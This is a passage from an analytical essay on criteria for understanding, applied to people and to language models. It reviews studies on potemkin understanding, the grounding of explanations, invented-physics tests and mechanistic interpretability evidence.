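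*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so describing a network's activity in ordinary words forces it into categories that may not fit. The paper therefore treats interpreting AI as partly a communication problem and proposes solving it as people often do, by inventing words. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

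To show that the idea can work, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Both words express human ideas, so the demonstration shows that people can teach a model a word. Understanding AI would require a person to learn a word for something only the model has, which nobody in the demonstration did.

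There is some evidence that the gap they describe exists. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. But failing to find a human concept in a layer doesn't prove that the layer contains a machine concept instead, let alone one that a person could learn.

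The AlphaZero study supports the argument only in part. The grandmasters improved without any new words, so a word isn't always necessary for using a concept. But they couldn't have taught a beginner what they had learnt, or easily checked whether two of them had learnt the same thing, and a shared word might have helped with both. The word might also be just an abbreviation, since the queen sacrifice uses only ideas that chess players have long had, though in an unfamiliar combination. An abbreviation can still be useful, as the word "odd" is for the stairwell with 20 switches.

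### Which conditions these experiments test

The arguments from cases suggested that a criterion for understanding should test use in new cases, allow for degrees, and take the recipient into account. The experiments meet the first of these requirements best. Someone who had only memorised answers would do badly in both *ConSim*'s final phase and the grandmasters' last set of puzzles. However, the new cases closely resemble the old ones. A grandmaster who has learnt a concept should also be able to recognise when it doesn't apply, and none of the puzzles was designed to test that.

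Degrees of understanding are harder to measure. The first and third grandmasters both ended with a score of 5 out of 12, but they had studied different concepts, so the equal scores can't mean that they understood the same thing equally well. They had also improved by different amounts, the first from 0 and the third from 3. An overall score also leaves out which questions each person got right, so it can't show that one person understands more in one respect and less in another.

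These experiments hardly test relativity to the recipient, the condition that matters most for the proposal that understanding is a map into the recipient's own vocabulary. Labarta and colleagues compared people who differed in eyesight rather than in the concepts they had. The grandmasters differed in what they knew, but each studied different concepts, so we can't tell whether one learnt less because of their own vocabulary or because of the material.

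A better test would measure people's vocabularies first and then give each group the same explanations. For the lamp, researchers could recruit electricians and people who know nothing about wiring, then teach half of each group the wiring rule and the other half the odd-number rule. If the proposal is right, the wiring rule should help the electricians far more than the others, while the odd-number rule should help both groups about equally. If the wiring rule helped both groups equally, the recipient's vocabulary would matter much less than the proposal implies.

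## Tests of understanding in language models

Language models are useful for testing criteria of understanding. A model can answer thousands of questions and starts afresh in each session, and researchers can measure and alter its internals. Grandmasters, by contrast, have limited time for puzzles, and nobody can look inside their heads to see what a lesson changed. Language models also separate abilities that usually go together in people, such as explaining a thing and doing it.

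### System, target and relation

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim to understand must specify a system, a target, and the relation between them. The system might be GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with internet access, or GPT-4 with a person guiding its reasoning. A target such as "language" could mean word meanings or syntax, and a system might understand one better than the other.

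Most disputes concern how a system must be related to a subject to understand it. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, while EQUATION calculates d = ½gt² and ignores air resistance. On some test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION 76 percent. On an ability-based account, understanding means performing well, so LOOK-UP seems to understand falling objects better. On a model-based account, it means having the right internal representation or procedure, which favours EQUATION. But LOOK-UP can't answer questions about times that aren't in its table, so an ability-based account that counts performance in new cases can also favour EQUATION.

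On an ability-based account, performing well on a test is understanding, whereas on a model-based account it is only evidence of an internal model, and examining the system's internals could show that it is absent. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent on the US bar exam. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because it usually comes with experience and an ability to handle new cases, but a language model may score well without having either.

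Some philosophers add that the system must have the right history, such as contact with real strawberries, or the right experiences. For example, a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is may mean that the daughter knows the word but hasn't felt love. The experiments below test neither requirement.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

An exam covers only a few of the questions one could ask about a subject. According to Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, this is enough for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible use of it into correct and incorrect, and let f* be the right interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that people actually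 have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose guests only ever believe one of three things about the stairwell lamp: that it is on when an odd number of switches is up, when any switch is up, or when the downstairs switch is up. Asking whether the lamp is on when both switches are up is then a keystone, because only guests with the right rule, the first, will say "off". But a visitor who thinks the bulb is dead will also say "off", and will be wrong about two of the other three settings. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. A system has it if it correctly answers a keystone for people but still has the wrong interpretation.

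To look for it, they used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right, and then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
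| write an example that meets extra conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| change an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

(The paper doubles the figures in the first row so that guessing scores 100 percent. An online critique, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves all three rows to undo this, which makes the other two look half as bad as they were.)

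In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give this combination of answers. The critique objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study measured no human baseline. This is a fair objection to using a definition as a keystone, since the novice who memorised an explanation of rainbows would also pass such a test. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer it with a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Its answers to ten further questions improved only modestly.

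A more serious problem is that some tasks required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Gemini 2.0 failed every one of these construction tasks but misjudged only 18 percent of the game theory examples it was shown, so it apparently had some grasp of the concepts and was bad at constructing tables to specification. The models misjudged 31 to 41 percent of the psychological examples, but these are a weak test for a different reason, because the right answer was the majority opinion of three experts about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, say, "naive cynicism".

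Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate session, asked it whether that answer fitted the concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves about 30 percent of the time. The other seven models did so less than 10 percent of the time, and one of them, o3-mini, less than 2 percent. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts, but their figures support this much better for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for the other seven.

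### Success and explanation in opposite directions

The potemkin study compares a model's statements about a concept with its use of that concept. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, instead examines whether a model understands why its own actions work. The experiments ran from December 2025 to January 2026, mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received some measurements, gave a diagnosis of the problem, chose a change from a fixed list, and received the result.

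In the first task, the language model tried to make short programs run faster by changing how the computer translates them into machine code. Its measurements gave only indirect information about what happened inside the processor. In the second, it adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network and could see directly whether the training was going well.

| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
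|---|---|---|
| speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| training a network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model predicted that handling several numbers at once would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor must fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the cache miss rate stayed between 22.17 and 22.18 percent. In the second task, the model correctly identified that a new training method had made the network unstable. After the model limited the size of each training step, the network's error on test images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

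The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so coherence doesn't indicate which kind of failure occurred. Chacón Sartori concludes that a system understands only if its explanation is coherent, the explanation matches reality ("grounding"), and the system acts because of it ("basing").

The numbers are less reliable than the argument. An explanation counted as grounded if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. A further experiment on the first task varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. In it, the average share of helpful changes never exceeded 33 percent, less than half the headline figure. The two tasks also differ in ways other than what the model can observe. For example, the second offers twice as many possible changes.

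The experiments also did not test basing directly. That would require altering the model's explanation and checking whether its choice changed. Limiting the step size is a natural response to instability, so in the second task the model may well have acted on its explanation but chosen a remedy that didn't work.

### Newer models

The models in the potemkin study are now about two years old. Later tests suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed, although they can't show exactly how much it has narrowed because they use different tasks.

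*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether answers fit a rule with how well they list answers that fit it. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. On one type of rule, they scored 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing. Both had a large gap on rules about computer code. Letting a model reason first closed the gap wherever it could carry out the rule step by step. The answer to whether a model understands a rule therefore depends on whether it is allowed to reason before responding.

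In cancer medicine, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models mentioned the right next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of cases. The most cautious models did this most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it least, but only because it more readily committed to an action, often a wrong one.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes the hardest of these tests for a model to pass from memory. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read plain descriptions of invented worlds. In one, force is proportional to velocity rather than acceleration, so a pulled block moves at full speed from the first instant. The models had to work out the rules, restate them in a usable form, predict new cases, and review their own work, each in a new session. They also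 had to avoid words such as "mass" and "velocity".

Only 6 of 15 trials in this world passed every required stage, although the predictions were correct in 14. In five of those 14, the model had failed to state the rules properly, which is the reverse of the potemkin pattern. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because each trial had only three numerical predictions and using a forbidden word was enough to fail. In a harder world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second, no trial passed. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics.

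*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) also found that accurate prediction and recovery of the underlying law did not always occur together. In a simulated world with an unusual law of drag, the AI predicted well in all five completed trials but recovered the law in only one. With an altered law of gravity, it recovered the law in four of five trials but predicted well over a long period in only one. The second result may only mean that small errors grow over time. The researchers had attempted 23 of 60 planned trials, so these figures are preliminary.

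Some wrong answers are slips, which a test can detect by repeating the question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models easy questions in groups of four variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right (four tries at each variant) in only about 86 percent of the groups. People got 90.8 percent right, but each answered only one version of a question, once, so we don't know how they would have done on 16 tries.

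### Evidence from inside

On a model-based account, we have to look inside a language model to tell whether it has a concept that it defines correctly but misapplies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which connects things that would otherwise be separate.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. The sign of it is a feature, a direction in the network's activity that stands for that thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. This shows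 that the feature affects what the model says, which a correlation alone would not show. But that setting is far outside the normal range, and in the experiments on small networks, such extreme values were a poor guide to what part of a network normally does.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of changes. Chen and colleagues describe one success and one failure. The internal activity of a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello contained information about the current position. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well enough to suggest that it knew the city, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

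Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. The evidence for it comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later suddenly does well on both. The network's internal complexity typically falls during this change, as a compact circuit replaces the memorised examples. The view of understanding as compression predicts this, although the classic cases are small networks that learnt arithmetic, not large language models.

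Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model doesn't discard its cruder methods when it acquires better ones. It may use different mechanisms for the same task depending on the wording. That could explain the potemkin results, if models recite definitions from memory but apply them with a less reliable mechanism. But Mancoridis and colleagues tested only behaviour, so nobody knows whether this happened.

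In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defines a system as understanding a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" connect this model to the thing, and the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and allows better-than-chance predictions. Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured, meaning that their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the thing they model and their knowledge consists of many local pieces with few shared principles.

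For example, one of Freeborn's networks learnt the shape of a landscape with a hill, a crater and regular ripples from 262,144 points, using only 697 adjustable numbers. It compressed the data, but nothing in it corresponds to the hill or the ripples, because networks of this type can only join flat pieces together. The pieces follow the ground closely inside the training area. Far outside it, the landscape's formula continues to produce ripples, but the network has a finite number of pieces, so its output must eventually continue in a straight line.

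Misaligned variables don't by themselves show a lack of understanding. Someone who uses the ends-first method to predict the lamp with three switches also uses a variable that matches no wire, but is still right in every setting. The misalignment matters when someone cuts a wire, or when another person has to learn the method. In this respect, fractured understanding resembles what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding. Freeborn doesn't extend the verdict to language models, which raise the separate questions of whether they understand language and whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

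### Would we say the same of a person?

Failure to produce examples of a concept is weak evidence against understanding it. If a person can hear that a singer is off key but can't sing in tune, we would say they know the melody and lack a skill. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is similar, since the model recognised the mistake. Failure to recognise examples is stronger evidence. Someone who recites the definition of a game theory concept but misjudges a quarter of simple examples, when guessing would get half wrong, has probably memorised more than they have understood.

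The two failures Chacón Sartori describes should also be judged differently. A baker whose bread rises for reasons other than the ones they give knows how to bake but doesn't understand why the bread rises. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a disease but can't cure it understands what is wrong with the patient. Chacón Sartori replies that such a doctor knows the limits of the treatment and can refer the patient, whereas the model prescribes with the same confidence whether or not its remedy is likely to work. The models in Zhang's study had a similar fault. When their earlier work contained an error, they reported none at least two thirds of the time. But people who overestimate how well they understand zippers have this fault too, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing.

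The criteria give different results for these models. Nearly all of the models, including those that misjudged a third of the examples, meet a criterion that requires only a correct explanation. In the five trials where a model predicted the invented world correctly but stated its rules badly, the model meets inference equivariance, which compares predictions with outcomes, at least for the cases tested. It fails Hills's list of abilities, which also requires the ability to explain. If understanding doesn't require putting a rule into words, as the case of the mechanic suggested, inference equivariance gives the better result here.

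In most of these experiments, however, the models supplied their own definitions and diagnoses, or worked out the rules from observations, instead of being given an explanation. The experiments therefore show whether a model can apply what it can state, but hardly test whether it can understand an explanation written in someone else's vocabulary. Language models would suit such a test well, because researchers can choose the texts a small model learns from, and so control which concepts it has before it reads an explanation.
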